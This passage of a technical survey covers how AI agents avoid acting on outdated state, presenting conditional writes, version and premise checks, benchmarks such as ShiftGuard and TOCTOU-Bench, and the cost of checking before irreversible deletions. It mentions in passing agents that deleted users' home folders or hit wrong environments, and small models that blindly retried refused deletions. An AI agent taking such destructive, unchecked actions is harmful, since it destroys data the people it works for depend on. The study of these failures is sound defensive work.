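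Agents respond to changes in their environment. Across 20 models and 7,040 tasks in *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), the average number of rounds of tool use rose from 10.72 before a change to 12.70 on the first task it affected. But more activity doesn't necessarily mean more checking of the current state. GPT-5.5 consulted its past records 6.41 times per task and GPT-5.4 only 0.14 times, but both made between 13 and 14 calls to the current environment.

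## Checks made as part of the write

An agent that has spent 30 seconds planning a deletion can check the artifact's reference count again before sending the command. The model might then take three seconds to process the reply and send the delete. If workers register one reference an hour on average, as in the earlier example, the risk that a new one arrives between the last read and the delete falls from 0.8% to about 0.08%. If the runtime repeats the read and sends the delete itself within a tenth of a second, the risk falls to about 0.003%.

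Reading the state again just before a delete may be good enough for an artifact that someone can rebuild, but a worker's write can still fall between that read and the delete, however short the gap. A conditional write closes the gap. The agent sends the condition along with the command, and the store tests the condition and makes the change in one indivisible step.

### Compare-and-swap, HTTP and Kubernetes

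The simplest conditional write is compare-and-swap, an operation built into most processors. It takes a memory location, an expected value and a new value, and writes the new value only if the location still holds the expected one. A version check does the same with a version number. For example, an agent that has read version 17 of a record can tell the store to delete the record only if it is still at version 17.

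On the web, a server can send a version label called an ETag along with a resource. The client sends the label back in a field named If-Match when it asks to change or delete the resource. If the label no longer matches, the server refuses the request with error code 412. The HTTP specification edited by Fielding recommends such conditions for preventing "lost updates", in which one client accidentally overwrites another's work. According to http.dev's *If-Match*, a client that gets a 412 should fetch the resource again and redo its change from the current state. A client can also send an asterisk instead of a label, but the server then checks only that the resource exists, which doesn't stop the client from deleting a resource that has changed since the client last read it.

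Some servers may not enforce If-Match. Participants in a February 2025 discussion on the HTTP working group's mailing list, including Strauss (2025), debated whether a server may ignore the field. Operators can test whether a server enforces it by sending a request with a deliberately wrong label for a disposable resource and checking whether the server refuses.

Kubernetes accepts conditions on deletions too. As Kubernetes' *Delete Options* explains, the server tests them before deleting and returns "409 Conflict" if they fail. The only two conditions listed in Kubernetes' *Preconditions* are the object's version and its uid, a permanent identifier that a new object of the same name doesn't share. The uid condition guards against the kind of mistake in the MongoDB test. A copy of the Kubernetes source code published by NetApp shows that the server checks the conditions twice, once early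 to save work and again during the deletion. Only the second check closes the gap between checking and deleting. Neither condition can express "no workload needs this storage", so a client can't use them to make a deletion depend on that.

### The deletion as one statement

A database can test the premises themselves. The following statement deletes the artifact using the pattern that Zheng and colleagues use for the database PostgreSQL, slightly simplified:

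```sql
UPDATE resources
SET fields = fields || '{"deleted": true}'
WHERE id = 'artifact-42'
  AND fields @> '{"references": 0,
                  "deleted": false,
                  "policy": "ALLOWED",
                  "integrity": "OK",
                  "environment": "test"}';
```

The second line marks the artifact as deleted, and the lines after WHERE are the conditions. The symbol `@>` means "contains". PostgreSQL returns the number of records it changed, which is one if every premise held and zero if any was false. If a worker is changing the same record at that moment, PostgreSQL waits for the worker to finish and then tests the conditions against the new contents. To turn this premise check into a version check, an engineer would replace the whole `fields @>` condition with `version = 17`.

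Zheng and colleagues do not include a condition on the environment, but one is worth adding because wrong targets caused most of the recorded agent losses. If the condition requires "test" and an agent connects to production by mistake, the production record doesn't match and the statement changes nothing. The expected value has to come from the task, because the check always passes if the agent copies the value from the record it has just read.

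A worker must also check that an artifact isn't marked as deleted before registering a reference to it. Otherwise it can attach a job to a file that a clean-up program is about to remove.

### ShiftGuard's forced races

ShiftGuard is the benchmark in which Zheng and colleagues compared these checks. It covers sixteen operations:

| Area | Operations |
|---|---|
| Job scheduling | restart, cancel, resume or scale a job |
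| Data pipelines | rerun a stage, promote a snapshot, roll back a release, change a database's structure |
| Storage | delete or move an artifact, publish a catalogue entry, rotate a storage key |
| Access rights | grant or revoke a role, rotate a credential, disable an account |

For each operation, the researchers had a second program make either a change that invalidated it or a matching harmless change. The failed validation and the audit note from the opening section are one such pair, and both raise the version number. A third kind of change adds a monitoring note elsewhere and leaves the version number unchanged.

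In the main test, the second program always made its change at the worst moment, such as between a check and the write that relied on it. No language model took part. A script proposed the correct action each time, based on the state before the change. Each method went through 3,520 trials on a real PostgreSQL database, and a separate program judged the results:

| Method | Unsafe writes | Harmless changes blocked | Safe outcomes |
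|---|---|---|---|
| write without checking | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| read again, then write | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| refuse if anything in the store changed | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| version check | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| premise check | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| serializable transaction | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |
| lock the record, check, then write | 0% | 0% | 89.8% |

The percentages depend on the mix of cases, so the more useful finding is that each method handled a whole class of changes either correctly or incorrectly. An invalidating change occurred in 1,600 of the 3,520 trials (45.5%), and the first two methods went wrong in all of them. Another 1,600 trials contained a harmless change. In 1,280 of these (80%), the change raised the record's version, and the version check refused every time.

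The last column counts a trial as safe if the final state was right, even when the second program had already done the work. Locking scored highest because the second program had to wait, so the agent's action often committed first, while it was still valid.

When changes arrived at random times, reading again worked far better. With sixteen programs constantly changing records and the agent pausing 0.3 seconds to think, writes without a check were unsafe in up to 66.0% of attempts. Reading again after the pause reduced this to at most 0.2% across all settings, because the second read usually came less than a millisecond before the write. A last-moment read by the runtime therefore prevents most accidents on a fast local database, although 0.2% may still be too high a risk for the only copy of a dataset.

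As the share of harmless changes rose from 10% to 70%, the share of attempts that the version check needlessly blocked rose from 4.8% to 45.5%. Speed hardly matters in choosing between the two checks, because the premise check typically took 0.19 milliseconds and the version check 0.10, while model inference takes seconds.

### Who supplies the version number

A version check protects a record only if it uses the version number that the agent actually read. Zheng and colleagues tested this with 3,456 proposals in which three small open models wrote the expected version themselves. The check let through unsafe writes in 4.9% of decisions when it used the models' numbers, and in none when the runtime supplied the number it had recorded during the read.

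Suppose the model reads version 17 of a record but writes 18 in its proposal. If an invalidating change then moves the record to version 18, the version numbers match and the store accepts the write, although the agent never saw version 18. Phi-4-mini gave a wrong version in 43.7% of its proposals, and 14.7% of its decisions ended in an unsafe write. The Qwen and Gemma models almost always copied the number correctly, and their rate of unsafe writes never exceeded 1.1%.

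Larger models probably make this mistake less often, but relying on them has no benefit, because the runtime already has the version number. The runtime must keep the version from the read that the agent based its decision on. If it instead fetches the latest version just before sending the delete, the check will almost always pass, even if the data has changed since the agent made its decision.

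### Premises that nobody listed

A premise check tests only the conditions someone wrote into it. Zheng and colleagues removed these conditions one at a time. Without the policy condition, the check missed every change of policy. Without the condition on the resource's own status, it missed outdated reads for thirteen of the sixteen operations. Reading the policy from an old cache was as bad as not checking the policy at all. Removing the integrity condition alone did no harm, because the check for whether the action had already taken effect caught the same cases. With both removed, some half-finished operations went undetected.

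They then tried five hazards that the listed premises didn't cover:

- a new reference to the artifact, stored in a separate table;
- an approval that had expired;
- a newer snapshot that was already in use;
- another rotation of the same credential already under way;
- a worker quota that had run out.

The premise check detected none of the five changes in any trial. The version check detected three, because they altered the record and so raised its version. It missed the new reference and the exhausted quota because those were stored in other tables.

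Version checks reject writes too often, but they also catch changes to the record that nobody anticipated. For an irreversible deletion, it makes sense to use a version check alongside a check of the listed premises, because a false alarm only requires another read and some more inference, while a missed change to an unlisted premise can lead to data loss.

The missed reference is the artifact example again, and the obvious repair is to have the delete statement search the reference table as well. Zheng and colleagues tested this repair and a stronger one, with 100 trials in each cell:

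| What the delete checks | Reference committed before the delete starts | Reference still being added when the delete starts |
|---|---|---|
| the artifact's record | deletes in all trials | deletes in all trials |
| the record and the reference table | never deletes | deletes in all trials |
| the same, after taking a shared lock | never deletes | never deletes |

The search fails in the second column because PostgreSQL takes the delete statement's snapshot before the statement gets the lock. The worker has locked the artifact's record and added a reference, but hasn't committed. The delete statement starts, takes a snapshot without the reference, and waits for the lock. Once the worker commits, the delete continues with its old snapshot, finds no reference and marks the artifact as deleted. This is a form of the write skew described earlier.

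The stronger repair splits the deletion into two statements within one transaction. The first only locks the artifact's record. After the transaction has the lock, the second statement starts with a new snapshot, searches the reference table and finds the worker's entry. The extra step added about 0.2 milliseconds. The problem can return if even one program, such as an old script, adds references without first taking the same lock.

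A database lock doesn't help if the premise is in another system. In one ShiftGuard variant, the software checked with a separate service that the action was permitted, then wrote to the database without checking the permission again. When someone revoked the permission between the two steps, the write went ahead every time. These cases made up 9.1% of all trials. With random timing, the rate was at most 0.5%. Zheng and colleagues suggest tying the permission to the write, for example with a token that the database validates when it makes the change.

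### What an agent does after a refusal

After a refusal, the agent may give up, read the state again or simply repeat the command. Zheng and colleagues gave four small models 1,839 refusals in which any retry would have been unsafe, and varied the wording:

| What the agent was told | Unsafe retries |
|---|---|
| the version changed, with a read from a possibly outdated replica | 48.2% |
| the version changed, with the current state | 26.6% |
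| a precondition failed, with the current state | 5.2% |
| which precondition failed and the value found | 1.6% |

Most of the improvement came from showing the current state and explaining that a precondition had failed. Naming the precondition added 3.6 percentage points, less than the five points that the researchers had set in advance as meaningful. The models also differed widely. With the current state but only a notice about the version, Qwen3-4B retried in 1.2% of cases and Llama-3.2-3B in 86.7%.

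With a premise check, an unsafe retry is mostly a nuisance, because the store rejects it again. A version check won't stop an unsafe retry once the agent has reread the record, because the runtime then holds the new version number. The store will accept a delete for that version even if the change that caused the refusal made the deletion unsafe. Only the agent's judgment can then prevent the deletion, so the wording of the refusal matters much more.

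### ATR and the 80-pound refund

A plain premise check either accepts or refuses. Lyu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts*, describe a system called ATR that distinguishes four outcomes. (They are a different group from the one behind *CoAgent*.)

In their example, an agent proposes to refund a customer 80 pounds for a defective product and waits for approval. The refund has five premises: the order was delivered, the product is defective, nobody has refunded it yet, the amount is within the agent's limit of 100 pounds, and the agent has authority to issue refunds. While the agent waits, any of these changes may happen:

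| Change | Outcome | What ATR does |
|---|---|---|
| the limit falls from 100 to 90 | KEEP | leaves the refund as it is |
| the customer's display name changes | REFRESH | updates the name and keeps the refund |
| the product turns out not to be defective | REPLAN | sends the task back to the agent |
| the limit falls to 50 | BLOCK | stops the refund |
| another worker issues the refund | BLOCK | stops the refund |

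All five changes would fail a version check, but ATR uses a changed version only as a reason to investigate further. It records which reads support each decision and which decision supports each action, so it can find the premises that a change affects and test only those. Just before the action, it rereads all the required evidence in case it missed a notification. Developers decide in advance whether a failed premise leads to REPLAN or BLOCK. If ATR can't check a critical premise, it blocks the action.

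Lyu and colleagues prove that an action can't commit through ATR while a critical premise is false, provided that the premise is among those the target system checks and five assumptions hold. ShiftGuard's failures show what happens when such assumptions don't hold:

- **ATR has recorded every piece of evidence that could affect the action.** A quota that nobody listed breaks this.
- **Each test correctly decides whether its premise holds.** A test that reads policy from an old cache can give the wrong answer.
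- **Any change that could affect a premise also changes its version.** A new reference in a separate table leaves the artifact at version 17.
- **The version sent with the action belongs to the values that ATR tested.** A number made up by the model may not.
- **The target system accepts the action only if all those versions still match.** A database that can't see the permission service can't guarantee this for permissions.

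ATR matched the expected outcome in all 210,000 test runs, but the runs covered only fifteen distinct cases. Lyu and colleagues tested five changes in each of three scenarios (refunds, cloud repairs and purchasing) and repeated these cases in shuffled order. The program is deterministic, so running a case thousands of times adds almost no evidence that it handles new cases. Developers wrote the premises and the expected answers, and the tests used no language model. The result is best read as fifteen passed tests and a good measurement of speed. With 4,093 recorded reads, ATR took 9.3 microseconds, while a method that scanned all of them took about 2,600.

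Two smaller tests are more informative about the risks. In one, the researchers randomly left out the only link between a critical premise and the action. The share of unsafe actions that got through closely matched the share of missing links, reaching 9.97% when 10% were missing. In the other, the refund policy changed after ATR's check but before the write. The refund went through in all 100 repetitions when only the order's version was attached to the write, and in none when the policy's version was attached too. ATR therefore leaves people with the hard part, which is writing down the premises.

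### When evidence, policy and authority are elsewhere

Attaching a policy's version to the write works if the database can check that version. But the policy often belongs to another system, as do the documents the agent relied on and the approval it received. *When AI Agents Commit* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a stricter standard for such cases, called Cognitive Serializability. It requires a single moment at which the database change and everything the agent was shown while deciding are all valid. The external facts must also stay valid until the change is safely stored.

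A document's status can change while its content stays the same. Suppose an agent decides to order parts from a vendor after reading the vendor's safety certificate, but the issuer revokes the certificate before the order is placed. The file hasn't changed, so a comparison with the original passes. The agent relied on the certificate's text and on its still being valid, so the system has to check each separately.

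The other main addition is a set of ways to keep an external fact true until the write is complete. He and Yu allow four:

- the fact is stored in the same database and checked in the same transaction;
- the external service reserves the fact for this particular action and promises not to change it until the action is complete;
- the external service takes part in a joint commit, in which all systems commit or none does;
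- the external service guarantees the fact for a fixed period, and the operator can prove that the write will finish within it.

An expiry date doesn't qualify, because a certificate valid until Friday can still be revoked on Wednesday.

With the second method, the runtime might ask the separate system that stores legal holds for a reservation covering only this deletion. That system would then accept no new hold on the artifact until the deletion had either committed or definitely failed. If the reply gets lost, the reservation has to stay, because a timeout doesn't prove that the deletion failed. Lawyers could then be unable to place a hold until someone finds out what happened. Many organisations would reasonably prefer not to give an agent the power to block legal holds, and in that case the deletion shouldn't go ahead automatically.

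He and Yu also require the database to store a receipt together with the change. An agent may record "artifact deleted" in its memory only once it has the receipt. This prevents the agent from basing later steps on a deletion that the database cancelled.

The strict standard rejects an action if anything the agent was shown has changed. A weaker version allows the action if it is still acceptable under the current facts, but it has to check those facts together. Suppose a company may owe a vendor at most 100, already owes 20, and the agent wants to place an order for 60. If the debt rises to 35, the order still fits, since 95 is below 100. If only the limit changes, falling to 85, the order also fits, since 80 is below 85. If both change, the order breaks the limit, since 95 is above 85. Checking each change separately, using the old value of the other, would miss this.

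In He and Yu's tests, 20% of the transactions had outdated external inputs. The strict version committed 80.1% of all transactions and the weaker one 92.8%. The checks added 3.22 milliseconds on average. He and Yu report correct handling of all 28 test scenarios, but in one of them the weaker version approved an order in every run on the grounds that 60 + 45, which is 105, is at most 80. Either the published numbers are wrong or the system approved an order that was over the limit, so the safety results deserve less trust than the definitions.

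### Preflight tools

Many tools don't accept conditions. For example, a shell command that deletes a folder has no option to delete it only if nobody needs it. Preflight tools inspect a command before it runs. The system can still change between that inspection and the write, but these tools can catch commands that were wrong from the start.

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) found that coding agents issued at least one command that relied on something missing, such as a file or software package, in 43.9% of 4,398 recorded sessions. The paper's tool works out what a command requires and checks for it without changing anything. On 2,508 test commands, 94% of its warnings were right, and it caught 72% of the invalid commands. It typically took 1.5 milliseconds, while language models doing the same job took 14 to 18 seconds and were less accurate. In 79 coding tasks, the tool cut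 the agent's working time by 15.8%, and the agent solved as many tasks as before.

This kind of check would probably have caught the missing folder in the Gemini CLI case. It would not have protected the users whose home folders an agent deleted, because those folders existed. StateMirror also allows a command when it can't determine whether a requirement holds. That is sensible when the worst result is an error message, but wrong when the command deletes something.

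*Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) covers file edits as well as shell commands. An agent can specify an edit by position ("replace lines 40 to 52") or by quoting the text to be replaced. Althoubi prepared 640 edits to Python files and then shifted or reindented the surrounding text. After a shift of one line, edits by line number damaged 99.1% of the files without an error message. Edits that quoted the exact text never did this, and failed if that text had changed.

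An edit that quotes the text it replaces works much like compare-and-swap, because it includes the expected value. Looser matching weakens this protection. When the tool accepted text that was merely similar, 2.3% of single edits went to the wrong place unnoticed, and 39.3% did when one change involved several passages. Even exact quoting checks only the quoted lines, so a colleague's change elsewhere in the file can still make the edit wrong.

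Althoubi also built an editing tool that refuses to make an edit when the match is ambiguous. It made one unnoticed mistake in 8,320 trials, but applied only about half of the single edits to altered files, compared with 98% for loose matching. A similar checker for shell commands caught 95.8% of invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10% of valid ones. The errors in the invalid commands were artificial, so real agents may make different ones. The checker also tests only whether a command is well formed, so it would pass a valid command to delete the production database.

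### TOCTOU-Bench and deliberate timing

In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) tested whether defences outside the write could make up for missing conditions on the write itself. Their benchmark, TOCTOU-Bench, contains 66 office-style tasks in areas such as email, calendars and bank payments. In 56 of them, the agent reads something and later acts as if it were unchanged. The agent ran on GPT-4o, now an old model.

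The first defence rewrote the user's request to discourage risky sequences of steps, but it reduced vulnerable plans only from 55 to 53. The second checked for pairs of tool calls known to be risky, but it detected only 14% of the vulnerable sequences that the agent itself produced. The third joined such pairs into a single tool, so the model no longer had to reason between the two steps. This cut the average gap between them from 1.70 seconds to 0.07 seconds.

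Together, the three defences reduced the share of completed runs with a vulnerability from 12% to 8%. On 66 tasks, that is a difference of about three, so it could partly be chance. The shortening of the gap to 0.07 seconds is more convincing, but the data can still change in that time. Running two calls back to back doesn't make them one indivisible operation unless the system behind them locks the data or tests a condition during the write.

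The remaining gap between the read and the write matters more if someone is trying to make the agent fail. Accidental changes happen at random times, so a gap that is twenty times shorter makes a collision roughly twenty times less likely. An attacker who can influence the data may be able to choose when it changes, or try repeatedly until one attempt succeeds. ShiftGuard's forced races are therefore a better guide to attacks than its random ones. Rereading just before the write failed in at most 0.2% of attempts with random timing, but in every trial where an invalidating change came between the read and the write. A conditional write leaves no such gap for an attacker to exploit, as long as its conditions cover everything the attacker can change.

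## Representing uncertainty and deciding when to check

Where the store can't check every premise as part of the delete, the agent or its runtime must decide whether to delete the artifact on the evidence it has, check further or leave the artifact alone. That decision depends on how the software represents what it doesn't know:

| Representation | Example for the artifact | What it lets an agent decide |
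|---|---|---|
| a confidence score | "90% confident that the deletion is safe" | whether the score is above a threshold for acting |
| a probability for each possible state | 97% unused, 2% in use, 1% wrong environment | which choice has the lowest expected cost, and which check would tell the states apart |
| a set of states not yet ruled out | unused; in use by a new job; wrong environment | whether the deletion is safe in all of them, and which state to rule out next |
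| a value with its source, time and scope, or "unknown" | zero references, according to the production store, at 12:00:02 | whether the evidence meets a fixed rule, and what to read again |

A confidence score is the least useful of these because it doesn't show where the doubt lies. A score of 90% could reflect doubt about the reference count, which the agent can read again, or about which environment the agent is in, which rereading the count won't resolve.

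### Why stated confidence misses hidden changes

In a simulated version of ShiftGuard, Zheng and colleagues had three small open models propose actions for the sixteen infrastructure operations, each with a stated confidence. The models made 3,456 proposals, and a fourth model, Llama-3.2-3B, repeated the test. The researchers measured how well confidence separated good proposals from bad ones using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen good proposal has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

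| Model | AUROC | Average gap between stated confidence and actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-8B | 0.572 | 38 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.536 | 29 points |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.519 | 37 points |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.407 | 37 points |

Blocking low-confidence proposals reduced unsafe actions only from 39.3% to 39.1%. Asking a model several times and checking further when its answers disagreed left 30.7% unsafe, compared with 30.2% when the same effort went into randomly chosen checks. An explicit warning about outdated state changed nothing for Qwen and Gemma. Phi declined more often after the warning, which prevented some unsafe actions but also some safe ones.

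The test's design explains these results, because it paired each dangerous change with a harmless one that looked much the same to the agent. A model works out its confidence from the prompt, so a hidden change that doesn't alter the prompt gives it no basis for a lower score. Moses's result implies that the expected AUROC for such pairs is 0.5 for any model. The models tested were small, and a stronger one might still judge visible problems better.

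To show when a check is needed, a signal has to come from something that the change affects. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, unsafe actions fell to 7.8% when the runtime made a quick check of the system before every action, and a more thorough check prevented them all. The researchers also trained a program to decide which proposals needed the thorough check, based on the age and status of the observation. It made no unsafe decisions under normal conditions, but 7.1 to 8.3% of the actions were unsafe when the observation was fresh and its status normal despite one kind of change.

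### Probabilities over states

Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, propose separating the record of uncertainty from the language model. Their engine is an ordinary program that holds a probability for every state the system could be in. It needs a model of the environment that specifies how states change and how likely each observation is in each state. After every action, the engine updates the probabilities in two steps:

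- It predicts how the state may have changed. For the artifact, some probability moves from "unused" to "in use" as time passes.
- It corrects the prediction with the new observation, raising the probability of states that make this observation likely.

The language model then chooses an action from the probabilities alone, without seeing the history.

The main test was a classic puzzle with a tiger behind one of two doors. Listening loses 1 point and identifies the tiger's side correctly 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10 points, and opening the other loses 100. After one noise, opening the door that seems safe is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. After two noises from the same side, the chance of being right rises to 97% and opening is worth about +6.7 points, so listening again after the first noise is worthwhile.

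Without the engine, GPT-4o, an old model, opened a door immediately and was right in 32 of 40 games (80%). Having it describe its beliefs in words made no difference. With the engine's probabilities, it listened 1.45 times on average and was right in 38 of 40 games (95%). But in a rerun of the same setup for another experiment, it was right in only 21 of 25 games (84%), close to the 80% without the engine.

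On a larger task with 64 states, the engine's average score was not statistically significantly better than the others. The paper's abstract reports gains over six other methods on both tasks, but Chattopadhayay and Halder ran only two of the six. The experiments therefore support the engine only weakly.

The approach has two drawbacks for infrastructure work. The number of states doubles with every yes-or-no fact, so thirty facts give more than a billion states. Errors in the environment model also make the probabilities wrong, and because the language model receives only those probabilities, it can't account for a danger that the environment model leaves out, even if a tool result mentions it.

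### Sets of possible worlds

An agent can also keep a list of the states it hasn't ruled out, without assigning them probabilities. *SafeCommit* (Akewar and Ranjan, 2026) calls each entry a world, meaning one combination of the facts that matter for safety. The software issues a certificate for an action only if the action is safe in every world on the list.

In one example, an agent has to delete temporary files and email a completion note. Its memory lists a folder it may delete and an address it may write to. Three worlds are possible: the memory is right, the folder now holds shared results, or someone has replaced or planted the address. Deleting is unsafe in the second world and sending is unsafe in the third, so neither action gets a certificate.

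SafeCommit then looks for a check that takes little effort and would rule out the worlds that block an action. Looking up who owns the folder and whether its path now leads somewhere else can settle whether to delete it. A directory lookup can do the same for the address. A general question such as "are you sure?" might settle neither. If no check helps enough, the software postpones the action, passes it to a person or declines it.

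SafeCommit scores each world by how badly it fits the evidence and keeps on its list those that score no higher than a cut-off. The score takes into account the age and source of each piece of evidence and any contradictions. The cut-off comes from past cases in which the true world is known. With 2,000 such cases and a target risk α of 5%, it is the 1,901st lowest score that a true world received. If new cases resemble the old ones, the true world stays on the list at least 95% of the time. A certified action is safe in every listed world, so it can be unsafe only when the true world is missing, which happens at most 5% of the time.

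The true world can also be missing because nobody proposed it in the first place. If that happens with probability β, the chance of an unsafe action is at most

β + (1 − β)α ≤ α + β

Akewar and Ranjan tested the method in a simulator in which each case had three to six worlds:

| Method | Unsafe actions | Tasks completed | Checks per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| act on the most plausible world | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0 |
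| check one world at random, then act | 4.8% | 95.2% | 0.64 |
| SafeCommit without checks | 2.5% | 44.7% | 0 |
| SafeCommit | 2.6% | 97.4% | 0.55 |

Most of the improvement came from checking at all, since even a randomly chosen check reduced unsafe actions to 4.8%. The certificate and the better choice of checks roughly halved the remaining unsafe actions. The simulator used no language model and its checks were never wrong, so the results show that the logic works but don't measure how well it would do on a live system.

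The main danger is that the agent's list of possible worlds omits the true one. Suppose the list includes a new job and a wrong environment but not a quarterly job that is currently switched off. Once the agent has ruled out the two listed dangers, the deletion is certified. In tests that left the true world off the list in 10.1% of cases, unsafe actions rose from 2.6% to 10.1%, and SafeCommit never declined to act. Better calibration can't fix this, because the cut-off applies only to worlds on the list.

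A 5% target is also far too loose for deleting data that nobody can restore, because it would allow up to 50 wrong deletions in 1,000. A 0.1% target requires at least 999 comparable past cases with verified correct answers, and few organisations have that many. Even then, the guarantee covers only a single decision, so an agent that makes many decisions needs a stricter target for each.

### Values that can be unknown

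The simplest way to represent uncertainty is to record each value the agent read, its source, when the agent read it and what it applies to. StateWise checks records like these before an action. SafeCommit builds its worlds from similar records, which also include the status of the tool that supplied the value. A program can apply a fixed rule to such records. For example, it could allow the agent to delete an artifact only if the production store itself returned a count of zero for that identifier within the last ten seconds.

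The record must allow "unknown" as a value. A query that times out or lacks permission may return an empty list, and software that stores this as zero references treats a failed read as a reason to delete. A value can also be unknown because sources conflict. *Springdrift* (2026) describes an agent runtime that keeps the higher-confidence fact when two conflict. This is convenient for everyday memory, but if one source reports zero references and another reports three, the runtime should treat the count as unknown until it finds out why they differ.

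The scope keeps the agent from applying a true statement too broadly. *CAPTURE* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for brevity in a daily team meeting. The agent should store this as a preference for that meeting, not as a general one. Similarly, an agent that learns that project A doesn't use an artifact must not conclude that nobody uses it.

A record like this doesn't show how much harm a mistake would do, though, so the ten-second rule treats every artifact alike. To adapt the rule to each artifact, an agent needs estimates of that harm and of how likely the record is to be wrong.

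### Estimating the risk from age

If a premise fails at a constant average rate, the chance that it has failed since the agent last checked it is

p = 1 − exp(−rate × age)

In the earlier example of a busy store that gains one reference an hour on average, a count of zero has a 2% chance of being wrong after 73 seconds and a 63% chance after an hour.

*Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) splits the age of a reading into the time before the agent decides and the time between the decision and the action. Reading again just before deciding shortens only the first part. Suppose that references to a little-used artifact arrive once a month on average and that a person takes three days to approve its deletion. Even if the agent read the count when it asked for approval, the count has a 9.5% chance of being wrong three days later. When a deletion depends on several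 independent premises, the rates at which they change add up. If the deletion policy also changes every two months on average, the chance that at least one premise has failed is 14%.

The formula misstates the risk when changes come in bursts. Suppose a store gains 24 references a day, all between nine and ten in the morning. The average is one an hour, so the formula gives a risk of 3.3% for any two-minute delay. But an agent that reads at 2:00 and deletes at 2:02 runs no risk, while one that reads at 8:59 and deletes at 9:01 runs a risk of about 33%.

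The simple formula also overstates the risk when facts can change back. *ERRAND* (Wu, Ding and Huang, 2026) uses a version with two rates, one for a fact becoming false and one for it becoming true again. If references arrive once an hour and last 20 minutes on average, the chance that the artifact is in use levels off at 25%, whereas the simple formula's estimate climbs towards 100%. This could explain why the share of changed verdicts hardly rose with age in one of the control systems Shraga and colleagues tested.

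Many systems assume a rate at which confidence decays. By default, Springdrift halves its confidence in every stored fact every 30 days. At that rate, confidence in a reference count falls by 0.1% in an hour, while the real chance that the count is wrong after an hour on the busy store is 63%. CAPTURE uses separate rates for different kinds of belief, which is better. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a more flexible curve that can drop early or late, but it measures age from the last time the agent retrieved the memory. An agent that keeps retrieving the note "this artifact is unused" would keep resetting the note's age without ever checking whether it is still true.

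Wu and colleagues tested what happens when the assumed rates of change are wrong. An agent that rechecked its knowledge on a schedule based on published half-lives succeeded in 68.3% of the relevant steps while the world changed roughly as expected. When the actual changes stopped matching the schedule, its success rate fell to 46.7%. ERRAND, which updates its estimates from what the agent observes as it works, stayed between 66.5% and 69.7%.

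The formula gives a risk of zero for a brand-new observation, so it accounts for stale observations but not for partial views or wrong targets.

Merimi and colleagues suggest that an agent should also arrange to hear about relevant changes. When the agent makes a decision, it lists three to eight events that would invalidate the decision, and a search program compares incoming news with the list. In a test on invented decisions, such as restaurant bookings, this method delivered 92% of the notices that should have changed a decision, compared with 62% when the program searched with the text of the decision alone. Once a notice arrived, the models changed course at least 91% of the time. Weaker models also overreacted. Qwen3-235B, for example, abandoned every plan affected by a disruption that had already ended. An agent that waits days for approval would benefit from such a list, but it would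 still need to check before deleting anything, because the method missed 8% of the relevant notices in the test.

### What a check is worth

A check is worth making only if some possible result would change what the agent does. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind *ContractBench*, build a method on this old principle in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*. They point out that valuing a check by how much it lowers the expected loss of the planned action always gives zero. If the agent is going to delete the artifact whatever the check returns, good and bad results cancel out on average.

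Let p be the chance that a premise is false, L the cost of a wrong deletion, K the cost of leaving the artifact alone, and c the cost of the check. Without a check, the agent picks the cheaper of deleting, at an expected cost of pL, and leaving the artifact, at a cost of K. After a check, it makes the same choice with an updated probability, p₊ if the result confirms the premise and p₋ if it contradicts it. The value of the check is the difference:

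min(pL, K) − [c + P(confirms) × min(p₊L, K) + P(contradicts) × min(p₋L, K)]

For example, when a reading of the busy store is 73 seconds old, the artifact has a 2% chance of being in use. The check costs $1 and is right 95% of the time, and leaving the artifact alone costs $100 in storage and an engineer's time.

- The check confirms the premise with probability 0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.932. The remaining risk is then 0.001 / 0.932, or 0.107%.
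- The check contradicts the premise with probability 0.98 × 0.05 + 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.068. The risk is then 0.019 / 0.068, or 27.9%.

Most contradictions are false alarms, because the artifact is usually unused. If a wrong deletion costs $300, the expected loss from deleting the artifact after a contradiction is $84, which is less than the $100 cost of keeping it. The agent would delete the artifact whatever the result of the check, so the $1 spent on checking would be wasted.

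When L is above $358, keeping the artifact is cheaper than deleting it after a contradiction, so the result of a check can change the decision. As long as a confirmation still justifies deleting, checking first costs 1 + 0.001L + 0.068 × 100, or 7.8 + 0.001L. Deleting at once costs 0.02L, so checking is cheaper when 0.019L exceeds 7.8, which happens when L is above about $410. Checking is also cheaper than leaving the artifact alone until 7.8 + 0.001L reaches 100, at L = $92,200.

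| Cost of a wrong deletion | Delete at once | Check first | Leave it alone | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $6 | $7 | $100 | delete |
| $1,000 | $20 | $8.80 | $100 | check |
| $50,000 | $1,000 | $57.80 | $100 | check |
| $200,000 | $4,000 | $101 | $100 | leave it |

Wang and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally for a single imperfect check. As the stakes rise, the best choice goes from acting to checking to declining, although checking may never be the best choice if it is expensive. At $200,000 the check is again worthless, even though an agent usually checks more when more is at stake. A confirmation would still leave an expected loss of about $215, so the agent should keep the artifact whatever the result.

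If the check were always right and cost less than $98, the agent should check at any higher stakes rather than decline without checking. Unlike a check made as part of the write, a separate read can't be that reliable, because the artifact's state can change afterwards. If the agent takes 30 seconds to act on a perfect read, the 0.8% risk that new references appear in that time makes deletion too expensive when the stakes are above about $12,000.

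### Repeated checks

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first one's. Two independent confirmations would reduce the risk from 0.107% to 0.006%, and checking twice would be better than declining to act for losses of up to about $1.7 million.

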